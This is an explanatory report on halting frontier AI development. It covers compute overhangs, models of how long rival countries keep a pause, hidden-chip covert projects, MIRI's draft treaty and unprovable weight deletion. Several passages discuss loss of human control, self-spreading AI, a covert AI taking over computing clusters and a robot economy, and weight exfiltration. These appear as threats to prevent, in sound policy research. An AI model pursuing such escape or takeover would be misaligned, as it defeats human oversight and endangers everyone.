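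Developers certainly need some experience with smaller training runs before attempting larger ones. A run of 10²⁸ operations should go better if the same engineers completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. After a halt, a developer that increased its training compute sevenfold in one step would probably waste some of that compute on faults like those recorded in Meta's 2022 logbook.

A halt would also interrupt several ways that AI progress speeds up further progress. Better models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, produce useful data and help write the code for their successors. AI Impacts concludes that losing these benefits makes a full catch-up less realistic. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because companies already have models that do a good deal of research work and could keep using them throughout a halt on training.

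An overhang does no harm while the limit holds. It becomes dangerous if the limit ends suddenly, whether because the law expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after learning of a rival's progress. After such a repeal, developers would probably be under great pressure to use every chip they had.

AI Impacts argues that time is most valuable to safety researchers shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, when they have strong models to study and a clearer idea of what they face. A rapid advance could eliminate that period. A halt that gave researchers two extra years with today's models might leave them worse off if they then lost six months with much better ones.

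### The search for earlier overhangs

In 2023 a researcher at AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of other technologies for the same pattern, in which a steady trend pauses and unusually fast growth then brings the technology back to the old trend. Most of the graphs came from a database with 135 records of production and cost and from 21 case studies of technological progress. For each candidate, the researcher checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs, such as engines or materials, had caused the fast growth. The researcher also considered technologies that governments had banned and then fully legalized.

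The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they didn't quite return to the prewar trend, and another pause followed.

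Other candidates were weaker. Optical cables stopped improving for a while and then caught up with their old trend, but the delay was technical, because the next design needed three changes to work together. US alcohol production could have shown an overhang after Prohibition ended in 1933, since general manufacturing methods had improved in the meantime. The researcher couldn't find suitable cost data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

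The researcher concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban. Governments rarely lift bans completely, and a ban drives away investors and talented people, who may not come back. Demand for the inputs can also fall. People normally expect little catching up after restrictions ease. Supporters of nuclear power, for example, hope that lighter regulation could bring construction costs back down to 1960s levels, but they don't expect costs to fall to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now.

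One reader suggested American warships as a counterexample, because the United States built aircraft carriers extremely quickly in the Second World War after years of treaty limits on its navy. The researcher found the data too unreliable to use. The war would also have led to a building boom even if there had been no treaty.

The search is only modest evidence against a full catch-up. Complete bans followed by complete legalization are rare, so an overhang had few chances to appear. AI developers can also turn more of their main input into a better product more easily than producers in most of the examples could. The 1961 return to nuclear testing, which isn't among the researcher's examples, shows that a pause can end in a burst of activity, although the number of tests is weak evidence of whether the weapons caught up with where they would have been.

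### Lifting a halt gradually

A government that still controlled the chips could end a halt without a sudden jump in training compute. AI Impacts suggests a limit on training compute that rises gradually. If the limit started at the pre-halt level and rose fivefold a year, training compute would stay two years behind its original path, however many chips had accumulated. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a similar limit for a later stage of AI development. Rodriguez and Cox explain that countries in that scenario limit growth to one doubling a year by trading a fixed supply of permits for compute.

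The chips added during a halt could even be useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a single AI laboratory whose compute quadruples every year. A laboratory that normally spends half its compute on making its models more capable could therefore wait a year and then repeat its original schedule with only an eighth of its compute, leaving the rest for safety research or customers.

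Lifting the restrictions gradually only works if they end by agreement. If a halt collapsed because one country had cheated, its rivals would have little reason to respect a rising limit, and a large overhang would leave them less time to respond. Controlling the supply of chips during the halt is therefore safer than relying on a careful plan to end it.

### When a delay is worth a later jump

Even if developers speed up afterward, a pause could reduce the total risk. Gan studies this for the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Following judgments by the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

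The monthly hazard, or rate at which the catastrophe could happen, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best model, v is how fast capability is rising and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, h, is the danger of running a model of that capability for a month. The second is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and k measures that danger per unit of added capability. Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.386.

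Gan supposes that safety research achieves nothing, so S stays at zero, to isolate the effect of growing compute. The laboratory pauses for 12 months at the start of the period. Its AI model is still fairly safe, with a hazard of 0.00235 a month, so the pause adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months during the pause. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the laboratory resumes at twice its original speed. It then spends less time running the more dangerous later AI models, which cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.201. The cumulative hazard falls to 1.213 and the probability of catastrophe to about 70%.

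The pause helps because of the overhang. If compute had stopped growing during the pause, the laboratory would have gained no speed, and the wait would have raised the probability of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points. If the pause begins after about month 13, the added danger is greater than the saving, because the saving is similar whenever the pause begins, while waiting becomes more dangerous as the model in use becomes more capable.

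The result also depends on how the danger per month from new models changes with the speed of development. Gan assumes that the two are proportional, so a laboratory that moves twice as fast faces twice the danger per month for half as many months, and the total danger from new models stays the same. Gan credits the main caveat to the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. In a passage from their paper, reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that faster growth adds risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. For example, if the hazard rose with the square of speed, a laboratory that moved twice as fast would face four times the danger per month for half as long, doubling the total.

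That seems quite possible, because a laboratory in a hurry has less time to test each model before building the next. But *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that risk is typically lowest when growth is above zero, because dangerous technologies already exist and further progress can help people deal with them.

Two other assumptions favor the pause. In Gan's scenario, compute grows fourfold a year even while the laboratory waits, whereas the world's chip stock has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. Gan's main scenario also includes no danger after the final milestone, so reaching it sooner looks safer than it would if the most capable systems remained dangerous. The 75% is a judgment, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10%.

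In the model, safety research makes a far larger difference than speed. If the laboratory pauses for 12 months at the start, moves its capability researchers' compute to safety work during the pause, and then repeats its original schedule, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. The size of that fall mostly reflects an assumption, since Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's guess about how much a safety regime could achieve. If researchers learned much less than that during a halt, the case for accepting a jump afterward would be weaker.

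People also disagree about when a pause would teach researchers most. Alexander describes a "surgical pause", which would start just before AI becomes dangerous because safety researchers learn more from advanced models. In Gan's scenario, an immediate pause is best even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for later models. The best time to start is then a little over nine months in, but waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe only slightly, to 27% from 30% with an immediate pause.

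## Models of how long rivals could keep an agreement

A government can lift a halt gradually only if the agreement behind it lasts until then. Two models from 2026 give very different estimates of how long rival countries could keep one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) finds that two rivals would stop gaining from compliance after about 19 months. The AI Futures Project forecasts that a secret Chinese project would succeed only in the 2040s, more than ten years after the agreement begins. The estimates differ mostly because the models define successful cheating differently and assume the cheater has different amounts of compute.

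### When only the leader stops

Gan describes a leader and a follower without naming the countries, although several of the numbers come from AI Futures Project work on the United States and China. As in Gan's single-laboratory model, the leader takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates software engineering (a capability of 0) to AI that outperforms the best human experts (a capability of 1). The follower's rate of progress is

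dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

where F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. Everything before the plus sign is the follower's own research. It starts from a base speed a, grows at the rate γ as chips accumulate, and also speeds up as better AI helps with the work, which φ represents. Gan again has compute doubling every six months, and because research speed rises only with the square root of compute, the extra chips double the pace every year.

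The term after the plus sign represents diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap (10.6% in Gan's main case). It continues after the leader halts because the follower can still learn what the leader already knows. The model therefore suits a halt that comes after much of the knowledge has spread.

One might expect a follower six months behind to catch a halted leader in six months. In Gan's main case it takes 12, because most of the follower's progress comes from diffusion and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Suppose the follower has been keeping pace, covering one month's worth of the leader's progress every month, with 0.2 coming from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. When half the gap is left, diffusion supplies only 0.4, and the follower's speed drops to 0.6. Near the end it is barely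 above 0.2. If the follower's own research stays at a constant speed, the time to catch up is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. Here u is 4 and δ is 0.8/6, or 0.133, so T is about 12 months. A follower that kept pace entirely by its own research would need only the original six.

The 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, then calculated that the two figures are consistent if diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share, and the calculated value depends heavily on the lag. In the simpler constant-speed version, with the same catch-up time, a four-month lag implies 94% and an eight-month lag implies 58%.

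In this model, halving the rate at which knowledge spreads to the follower lengthens the time it needs to catch up with the leader from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Better secrecy therefore helps even when the follower already knows a lot, but it adds only months to a halt.

The leader could also slow down without stopping. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research would run at about 13% of the leader's full speed, so the leader needs only modest progress to stay ahead. In Gan's model, the leader can stay ahead while cutting capability research from 50% of its compute to about 0.9%. If it cuts to 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

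Staying ahead doesn't make the world safe if the follower is still racing. With both countries at full speed, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the chance falls to 29%, but only if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps by some defensive action. If the follower keeps going until it finishes too, the chance is 99% without the pause and 94% with it. Some domestic safety rules increase the risk. For example, a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader when AI is already very capable and lets the follower catch up.

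### How an agreement loses its hold

If both countries stop, the six-month gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips, so a follower that cheats later catches up faster. A follower that secretly restarts on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. A monitoring system that takes ten months to discover a secret program would give the leader enough warning at the start of the agreement but not a year later.

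Gan then asks when cheating would pay. Each country can pause or advance, and the payoffs in the main example are as follows.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Gan's model sets the value of survival at 1 and of strategic control at 4, and assumes that each country expects half of that control unless only one of them advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance and each gets 1.0.

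Monitoring can change this. Suppose it would uncover a secret program at an average rate of m findings a month, and the rival has w months to respond before the cheat catches up. The cheat then escapes with probability e^(−mw) and gets 3.2. Otherwise the rival restarts its own program and both get 1.0. The rival has a reason to carry out this threat, since waiting would leave it with 0.6. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

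e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5,

which works out to m ≥ 0.383 / w. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the agreement needs.

Monitoring must also cost each country no more than it gains by cooperating. Gan sets that cost at 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. Combining the two limits gives a critical window of 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost each country more than it gains by cooperating.

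This kind of deterrence can work even when detection is very poor. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that removes the incentive to cheat catches only 32% of secret programs in time. A government that cheated anyway, through misjudgment or because it valued control more than the model assumes, would succeed 68% of the time. Catching 90% of programs within the first 12-month window would require about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

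Even with adequate monitoring, racing by both countries is also a stable outcome, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by advancing too. The model shows when an agreement could hold, but not that the two countries would reach one.

### Assumptions that move the date

Gan says that 18.9 months isn't an estimate of how long a real treaty would last. The payoffs, the monitoring cost and the growth of compute are all assumptions, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different dates.

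| Change to the main case | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs a month to restart its program | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control after a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
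| The follower keeps pace by its own research alone | Never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the game stops applying at month 31.8. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, so by month 31.8 a cheater could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

Matched safety research makes the agreement more valuable. In the main case, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement also commits the follower to the leader's standard, and inspectors can check this, the simulated risk from a 36-month joint pause falls by 32%. Gan applies the same cut to the assumed 10% risk under cooperation. Each country then gains more by complying and will pay for more monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

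A treaty could change the growth of compute more directly than any of the model's other assumptions. Refitting Gan's equations to the 2.6-fold yearly growth of the world's chip stock, instead of fourfold growth, gives a date of roughly month 26. If the pause also stopped chips from accumulating, γ would be zero and a cheater would need just as long in the third year as on the first day, so the agreement would have no expiry date of this kind.

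The model assumes that both countries stop capability research during the pause and that nobody else improves the methods. But universities and companies elsewhere might keep publishing, and a secret program could start from their findings. The window could then shrink even with a fixed number of chips.

Rivals that are more evenly matched have less time to respond to cheating. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, which in the main case is too short for an agreement to start. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible. If the countries are also equal in capability, one that cheats takes the lead at once, so the result depends on how big a lead is decisive. Cooperation is worthwhile until month 12.4 if a decisive advantage takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but never if it takes only six. This is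 worrying for an agreement between the United States and China, because Amodei estimates the American lead at only six to twelve months.

Gan also assumes that passing a frozen rival is a strategic victory in itself. In the main case, even if a follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the full 36 months, the leader would still reach the top of the capability scale first, at month 39.6. This is because the follower, once in front, has nobody to copy and is slow at its own research. If only finishing first mattered, this follower would gain little by cheating, and the 19-month limit would disappear.

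Governments have to be worried enough about a race to pay for monitoring but still willing to race if the other side cheats. When Gan replaces the assumed catastrophe risks with those from the simulation, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible. After six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation is worthwhile from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk from full-speed development is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the agreement lasts almost no time.

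In Gan's model, the price of monitoring includes only money and effort. Coe and Vaynman object that inspectors may learn things that endanger the country they inspect. Including that risk would raise the price, possibly by a lot, and doubling it is enough to prevent an agreement altogether in the model. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would make agreement harder. Repeated dealings could make it easier, because a country that cheats today may lose the benefits of later agreements.

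### A covert project with hidden chips

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a verified slowdown by the United States and China, with a side branch in which China cheats by running a secret project. A reader on LessWrong took this branch to mean that the project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. The pause takes full effect in early 2030, and in the version without an agreement, superintelligence arrives in 2031. The reader asked why the secret project should take "10+ years to do 1 year of work".

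The authors answered that the project has very little compute. In the branch, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, around half of them for AI research. The authors have also said that a covert project would have roughly one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal.

How much this slows the project depends on how well researchers can manage with fewer chips. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* follow-up, a list of suggestions for further work, gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute makes rapid AI progress six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship holds for a 30-fold cut, the slowdown is

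6^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 14,

so a year of work takes about 14 years. That is close to the date in the branch. At the ends of the interval it takes about 6 or 22 years, so the covert project could succeed anywhere from the mid-2030s to the early 2050s. The modelers say most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now, the same problem that makes g so hard to estimate.

The size of the hidden stock is also uncertain. A reader's reply quotes the modeling project's supplement as saying that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The reader gave the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and one of the modelers noted that this was before accounting for detection. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports a similar figure, saying investigators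 could trace 98.5% of existing chips through data centers and sales records, leaving 1.5% untraced. If 500,000 chips give a covert project a thirtieth of a leading company's compute, 1.5 million would give it a tenth. A year of work would then take about six years, and the covert project would finish around 2036.

Chip smuggling into China is evidence that a country can acquire chips in secret on this scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate was 660,000, more than the branch's whole hidden stock. But the smugglers only had to evade American officials. Under an agreement, inspectors inside China would also be looking for the chips, many of which would be old by 2030. A secret project would also need to bring the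 chips together and power them.

Modelers at the AI Futures Project put the chance that a covert project would build AI matching top human experts before 2040 without being detected at around 10%. They put the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade by then at about 50%, so they are much more worried about the agreement collapsing openly.

### Objections to the covert-project forecast

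Readers' main objection was that Plan A requires companies to publish their research, so a covert project could use everything the legal laboratories discovered. For this reason, Plan A aims for legal progress to come mainly from adding compute, which a secret project can't copy, and ideally from methods that work only at large scale. If most past gains did depend on scale, as the MIT retraining experiments suggest, a small project would gain much less from the published papers than the legal laboratories do.

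A radically more efficient way to train AI would undo this defense. One reader of the AI Futures Project's follow-up pointed out that a human brain may need only about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly what one H100 can perform. If so, even the smaller hidden stock could run hundreds of thousands of brain-like systems, provided someone knew how to build them. The modelers think such sudden leaps at low compute have been rare, and people have long tried to imitate the brain without success. That is a reason to think such a leap unlikely, but a single one would make the forecast wrong.

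Another reader asked why the covert project should start so far behind, since it might begin with models close to the frontier or steal better ones later. Under Plan A, the legal laboratories' AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, so a covert project that stole the weights then would skip most of the remaining work. The AI Futures Project treats security against theft as an open problem, and its plan relies on both countries eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible. It also wants better limits on how much a covert project could gain by distillation.

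Some objections suggest a secret project would do worse than forecast. One reader expected AI chips to break after about five years of use and asked how the project would replace them. If that lifespan is right, most chips hidden in 2030 would have failed by the mid-2030s, long before 2043. The AI Futures Project expects detection to improve. By 2040 in its scenario, inspectors have reliable lie detectors and AI systems that can audit a site without revealing its secrets. It considers such lie detectors about two-thirds likely under the plan. Without them, it thinks inspectors would probably still find a secret project of this size, but it is less confident.

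The forecast also applies only to a world in which legal AI continues to advance. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, thinks a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. In a complete halt there would be no open projects to outpace it. The reader who had asked about worn-out chips proposed destroying many of the existing chips and the factories that make them. One of the scenario's authors responded that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A but might matter if everybody else had lost theirs. The reader replied that Plan A was more vulnerable, because a secretly built AI could take over part of the large computing clusters and robot economy that the plan allows. The reader thought that in a world that had dismantled its chip supply, espionage would have a better than 70% chance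 of exposing a covert project, and the other side would very likely bomb it. The project would also have no legal research to copy and no stronger models to steal, so it would probably take longer to succeed.

The forecasters had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they say they remain substantially uncertain. They think further work could easily improve the analysis.

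### Why one model gives months and the other years

The follower in Gan's model has a much easier task than the covert project in the AI Futures Project's model. The follower only has to close a six-month gap with a rival that has stopped advancing, and it cheats with its whole national research program and a stock of chips that grows throughout the pause. The covert project has to reach a new level of capability with the few chips it has managed to hide.

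Suppose the follower can cheat only with a fixed, hidden stock of compute, a thirtieth of what it usually uses for research. Under Gan's equations, its own research then runs about 5.5 times slower, and it takes about 29 months to catch the frozen leader, whether it starts on the first day of the pause or in the second year. That is more than four times the critical window of 6.89 months, so at the same monitoring cost, the follower would have no incentive to cheat at any point in a three-year pause. But a small hidden site is harder to find than a national program, and if each detection cost more than about four times as much, the agreement would still fail. Most of the follower's remaining progress in this calculation comes from diffusion, so the result also depends on how much of the leader's knowledge it can obtain.

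Under both models, the inspectors' priority is therefore to account for nearly all the chips. If they can, Gan's 19-month limit is probably too pessimistic about secret cheating. If they can't, or if a country expels the inspectors and uses its declared data centers, the covert-project forecast no longer applies and the response time is closer to Gan's few months.

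## What would have to be dismantled

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is the most detailed published plan for accounting for nearly all the chips. They want a halt that could last for decades, so the draft is useful evidence of what such a halt requires. They campaign for a halt, so they have a reason to call their plan workable, but they have little reason to exaggerate how strict it must be, since each extra restriction makes governments less likely to sign.

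### MIRI's draft agreement

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and form its governing council, which could later admit other states. A technical body would organize inspections and update the limits on training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must hand over the code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
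- Anyone who further trains a model from before the agreement must stay below 10²³ FLOP.

Smaller runs need no permission. The technical body could also allow larger ones for narrow purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine.

The ban starts at about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest recent models. To allow for better methods, Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in August 2025. Developers have already made some of those improvements. To be as strict now as it was then, the limit would have to be about four times lower if methods improve threefold a year, or about twenty times lower if they improve tenfold.

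To make illegal training impractical, the draft bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect university laboratories and small companies but hardly any private individuals. The figures in the table below come from Scher and colleagues, except the times for a frontier run, which extend their arithmetic. Their arithmetic assumes 8-bit calculations, so the chips work about 2.5 times as fast as in the report's earlier examples.

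| H100-equivalents in one place | Time to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for a frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP | How easily authorities could find them | When authorities would register them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Easily | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Probably easily | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | With difficulty | Day 100 |
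| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | With great difficulty | Year 2 |

The clusters that could carry out a frontier run soon are the easiest to find, which is the best argument for controlling chips. Limits on smaller clusters are much harder to enforce. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to bring in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but the drafters' own timetable leaves the smallest unregistered until the second year.

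The 16-chip rule also does little to enforce the limit on further training. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about ten weeks to reach 10²³, so someone with a legal, undeclared cluster could exceed the limit for improving an open model within three months. The rule also caps memory at 1,280 gigabytes, which is too little for the full version of Kimi K3 but enough for the compressed one. Private owners could therefore keep running a model of that class without telling anyone.

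Authorities would use sales records, satellite images and electricity data to look for chips, and would pay owners to report them. Owners could keep their chips. Large data centers would stay where they are and admit inspectors, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a monitored building and use them remotely. Governments would have to announce every transfer of chips 14 days in advance. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

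Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, at least with the methods of 2025. Slow cables between the chips would therefore leave them usable for running existing models but nearly useless for large training runs. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they couldn't tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

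New chips would remain legal as long as inspectors could follow them from the factory to a monitored site. The draft treats factory equipment more strictly than chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years but a factory can keep making new ones. A country might otherwise join the agreement, build up its own chip industry and then leave. The council could also cap yearly chip production to prevent an overhang.

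### Why the draft also restricts research

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but that chip limits would fail without it. As methods improve, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think they shouldn't try. Progress can also jump with little warning, and researchers might find an approach unlike today's neural networks that needs far less compute from the start.

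The formula for closing a gap in compute shows how far the research limits would have to slow progress. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, and the legal limit stays at 10²⁴. The limit holds for a year even if the compute needed falls 60-fold a year, the highest estimate of progress. It holds for five years only if progress stays below about 4-fold a year, and for twenty years only if it stays below about 1.4-fold. The MIT retraining experiments suggest that improvements in existing methods might be that slow once compute stops growing. But all the central estimates for recent years are higher, so a twenty-year halt would need either a large fall in the rate of discovery or a legal limit that keeps dropping.

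The draft covers research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, let people train them outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. The technical body would decide which of these projects may continue under supervision and which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal.

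American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers would get asylum, and no confidentiality agreement could bind them. Inspectors of legal training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

The draft allows up to 20 short-notice inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the council has to approve each inspection unanimously, and its first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft relies on spying and sanctions to make up for this, so it is weakest where the two governments distrust each other most.

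The checks would probably work much better against companies than against small groups. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary hardware might be able to develop a different kind of AI. Half of the past innovations in Barnett's audit could have been developed on a single modern server, which the draft would let anyone own. Research limits could still slow progress a lot, because most researchers want to keep their jobs and stay within the law, and discoveries spread slowly when nobody is allowed to publish them.

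### Costs to free expression, privacy and the economy

A ban on publishing and teaching would conflict with free-speech law in many countries. American law already treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Whether that is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped its case against *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be harder to restrict than bomb design, because far more people do it and because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train will often do the same for a general one.

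How much the ban covers depends on its wording. The version in Scher and colleagues covers methods that would "significantly" raise capability or "dramatically" cut the compute required. *Article VIII*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has neither qualification. It restricts any improvement in the capability of frontier models or in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", which could include a technique that only makes a chatbot answer faster. The broader wording leaves less room for evasion but would outlaw much of current computer science.

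Scher and colleagues concede other drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI, and American companies would give up their lead. Inspectors might leak secrets, and investors would lose money. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers. The paper's reply is that a race to superintelligence threatens freedom more, because between one and ten people might end up controlling it. That will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because to anyone else the draft would create a lasting system of surveillance to prevent something that may be far away.

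Scher explains in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that these costs weigh more than in earlier treaties because private companies develop AI, and the same improvements make it both more useful and more dangerous. When governments restricted CFCs, the whole CFC market was worth around $10 billion, a tiny fraction of Nvidia's value alone.

### Changes that governments could not reverse

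A government might decide to put off these costs until the danger is clearer. *The Closing Window*, which MIRI researcher Peter Barnett published in August 2026, examines what a government could lose by waiting. Barnett uses the draft treaty as his model of a working halt and lists 15 developments that could make such a halt much harder or impossible. They fall into four groups, and he judges how easily governments could undo each development.

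| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | None | Too many untracked chips; chip production in too many places | Ways to fool the monitoring |
| Limits on training | Continued algorithmic progress; new approaches that need less compute | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research limits | None |
| Dangerous models | Their development; their release; AI that spreads and runs by itself | None | None |
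| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; a conflict or a shift in power between states | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; unwillingness to enforce the rules |

Everything in the column of nearly irreversible changes is knowledge or software. Governments could in principle recover untracked chips, though at great expense. The ratings are one researcher's judgment, and some seem debatable. For instance, inspections might be politically harder to restore than "reversible" implies. But the contrast between hardware and knowledge is consistent with the other evidence on released models and past bans.

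Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help develop another model that could, or do either after modification. While no such model exists, inspectors have to watch only the large clusters that could train one. Once one exists, they also have to watch every cluster that could run it, some of which might be just a few chips in an office.

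Barnett assumes that today's models fall short of this definition, and the draft treaty lets people keep using them. METR's October assessment makes that assumption harder to defend. If AI already accounts for most of a near-doubling in Anthropic's pace, the company's best models may substantially help to build more dangerous ones. A halt that began in December 2026 would probably have to restrict what companies use such models for internally, as well as what they train.

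Nobody knows how many chips can spread, or how capable a model can become, before a halt stops being feasible. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends cheap preparations now, such as locating chips, making new ones report their location, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. None of these would stop anyone from developing AI, so governments could adopt them without deciding whether they want a halt.

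### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

A government could order companies to delete their unreleased models, but other governments could not confirm the deletion. *The Closing Window* calls the verified deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of the world's declared chemical weapons factories because they could visit the buildings, whereas a model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

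Ordinary training also creates many copies, because developers spread the model over many chips and repeatedly save its weights in case something fails. A company that had deleted every copy could not prove it, even with a tamper-proof record of every saved file, because someone with access to the hardware might be able to extract the weights without leaving an entry. The developer is better placed to do this than any outside thief.

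Guarding the weights is more practical than deleting them. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would hold the strongest models in sites with outside connections so slow that, according to Astral Codex Ten, smuggling out the weights would take decades. Guards would also search everyone leaving the site to make sure they weren't carrying storage devices. Such a site can keep a model from leaving once the guards are in place, but it does nothing about copies made earlier.

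Chip controls would limit what someone could do with a hidden copy of a model, since they would need a large data center to run enough instances to replace a laboratory. It would still be worth ordering companies with poor security to delete their models, because thieves would have less to steal.

### Plan A: public research and destructible chips

The AI Futures Project takes almost the opposite approach to research. Its Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on July 9, would delay superintelligence until 2040 without a complete halt. The United States and China would take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them all into data centers both sides can inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability until it reached the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and keep it there for several years.

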